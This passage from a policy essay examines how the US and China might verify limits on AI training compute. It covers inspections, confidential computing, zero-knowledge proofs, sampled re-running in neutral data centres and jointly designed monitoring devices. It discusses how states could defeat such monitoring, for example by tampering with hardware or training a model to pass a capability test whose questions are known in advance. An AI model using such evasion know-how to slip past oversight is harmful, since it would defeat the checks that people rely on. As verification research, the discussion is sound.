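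Their conclusion is about military uses of AI, which may differ from civilian uses only in software. Their study also left out components such as microprocessors, so it does not directly test limits on chips. Daley places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. These clusters are industrial installations that use a great deal of power, but the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies.

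The answer therefore depends on the rule. A ban on large unregistered clusters is more like a limit on warships, while a rule about what registered chips may compute is much closer to the dead zone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, while the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to inspect. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had become larger, and American analysts could tell them apart. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then enter a commercial data centre without seeing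 military work. Military data centres would still need some form of verification, or a cheater would train there.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that fear of spying and fear of cheating can reinforce each other. A government worried about spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first government more worried about spying.

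AI could speed this up by helping analysts draw conclusions from harmless-looking data. Suppose a laboratory reported each month only whether it had carried out a large training run. After two years, an analyst might know how often it trained new models and when to expect the next one. Records of chip failures could show that a country's computers were unreliable, which it might want to hide as Britain hid its empty stores. Analysts could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. They could also keep the records and study them again with better AI, so a cautious government would have to consider what its rival might learn from the data in ten years.

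For this reason, Daley thinks better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman expect better satellites to help, because satellites can replace inspections. Both can be right, since a country can refuse to hand over records for its rival's AI to analyse, but refusing to sign won't stop the rival from improving its own satellites.

The loop is an argument about how governments are likely to behave, and the INF negotiations are a counterexample. Once American officials imagined Soviet inspectors in their own factories, they asked for less access and accepted that some violations might go unnoticed. Reciprocal inspections can therefore lead governments to demand less access. This may work less well if one country has many more secrets to protect than the other.

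Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country could check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley expects this to slow the loop rather than stop it, and thinks no one has yet shown that it can be done for large AI clusters against a determined state.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Computer scientists have developed ways to check private data without reading it. Harack (2026) describes the basic idea in *AI Verification*. Both sides inspect a checking program and agree on exactly what it does. The owner then runs it on the private data, and the other side receives only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Unlike a human inspector, who will remember whatever else is in the building, the program can be written to keep only the result.

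One way to produce that evidence is confidential computing, in which a chip shields data from the people operating the machine and confirms which program it ran. Recent Nvidia chips support it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which each organisation kept its own data private. Harack thinks this approach could be used widely now for commercial models. But companies designed confidential computing for business customers, and Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

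A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a laboratory could prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without showing its code or data. Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what it reveals, under stated assumptions. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and whom to trust with ambiguous evidence. The proof also covers only the computation that the laboratory chose to prove something about, so it cannot rule out other computations on hidden chips.

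### Re-running samples in a neutral data centre

For more sensitive work, Harack suggests recording the computation first and checking it later. During a training run, hardware in the data centre produces cryptographic commitments. These work like fingerprints, identifying the data without revealing it, and any later change would produce a different fingerprint. Afterwards, the owner takes the data to a highly secure data centre that both countries oversee. Computers there check that the fingerprints match and that the work followed the rules, and release only the result of those checks.

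The computers would need to repeat only a sample of the run. Suppose a laboratory divided its run into 10,000 parts and misreported 1 percent of them. Re-running 100 parts chosen at random would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one false part, and re-running 300, or 3 percent of the work, would have a 95 percent chance. If the laboratory needed to falsify only one part, re-running 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of detecting it.

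A neutral data centre would protect the inspectors' secrets too. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. And if a laboratory knew the questions in advance, it could train its model to pass the test while still defeating the purpose of the rule.

### Who would build the monitoring devices?

This scheme depends on the hardware that produces the fingerprints. If the owner can tamper with it, the neutral data centre may receive an accurate record of the wrong computation, and if the other country can, it may use the hardware to spy on the owner. Harack and colleagues therefore propose devices that do only one job, which are easier to examine than a general computer. The missile sensor in the INF Treaty worked on much the same principle.

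Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough, because chip companies rush to release products and do not usually plan for attacks by powerful states. Even a published design might contain a weakness that nobody noticed. Some people suspect, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If experts from both countries designed a new device together and justified every choice to each other, a hidden weakness would be harder to include.

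If the two countries could not work together that closely, each could supply its own processor for the same device. The device would shut down if the processors gave different answers, so neither country could falsify the result alone. Aarne and Petrie expect the added overhead to be tolerable if it raised the total from, say, 5 percent to 10. However, either country might be able to disable the other's computers by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

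Inspectors would also need to watch the factories and test finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors took apart one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If only one device were compromised, their chance of finding it would be 0.1 percent. A state would have to compromise many devices to hide a large training run, but one compromised device might be enough to copy a model's weights out of the system.

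### When could this be ready?

Harack and colleagues made cautious assumptions when they estimated that it would take five years to make data-centre rules verifiable. They assumed, for example, that algorithms would improve quickly and that inspectors would have to check even secret government work. They expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to still be difficult to verify by then. Work that began when their report appeared in July 2025 would finish in mid-2030, but in April 2026 Harack was still urging governments and companies to begin.

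In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools were still not ready. Countries that agreed to pause training now would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. This would leave the hardware idle but expose fewer secrets, because inspectors would not need to know what the chips had been computing.

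Neither government has publicly said which of these methods it would accept. The most direct attempt to find common ground is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers wrote together and the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It describes approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies. It is encouraging that the researchers agree the question is worth studying, but they do not speak for their governments.

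Chinese experts may be especially wary of methods designed in America. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong complains that judgements about Anthropic's Mythos model relied mainly on American standards for an American product, with little openness about who made them. Dong is discussing the release of a commercial model, but a Chinese official could make the same objection to an American monitoring device.

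Coe and Vaynman note that an international inspectorate could in theory remove the problem completely by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it, as the CIA did in Iraq. It would also be hard to staff, because AI companies pay much more. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

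### Testing before a treaty

Scientists could test these methods before any treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. Its seismologists spent two decades preparing the test ban's monitoring system, so when negotiators were ready, they did not have to start by arguing about what the instruments could detect.

Two decades would be far too long for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, which would mean 10 to 40 changes in that period. The seismologists also had the advantage of working within established arms control institutions. Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as unofficial or separate national exercises. Chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories, government agencies and independent scientists would measure what each system detected, what it leaked and how quickly it gave a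 warning.

They would also try to defeat the systems. Daley suggests that they agree in advance on which kinds of attack to consider, disclose who pays for the work, have other teams repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. A trusted panel could keep the most useful methods of cheating secret. Opponents could still object to a treaty, but would find it harder to present every imaginable form of cheating as a new discovery.

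The US–China dialogue could organise some of this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using it to prepare verification measures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become an arms control negotiation. The dialogue could meet both aims at first, because testing a monitoring device does not commit either country to a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander also want both countries to send real technical experts, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust.

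The tests themselves could expose secrets. Scientists could avoid much of that risk by starting with older chips and published models. These tests would show whether a device worked and what it leaked in ordinary use. To find out whether it could withstand an intelligence agency, they would need people with an agency's skills to attack it, and both governments would be reluctant to reveal their methods of attack to each other.
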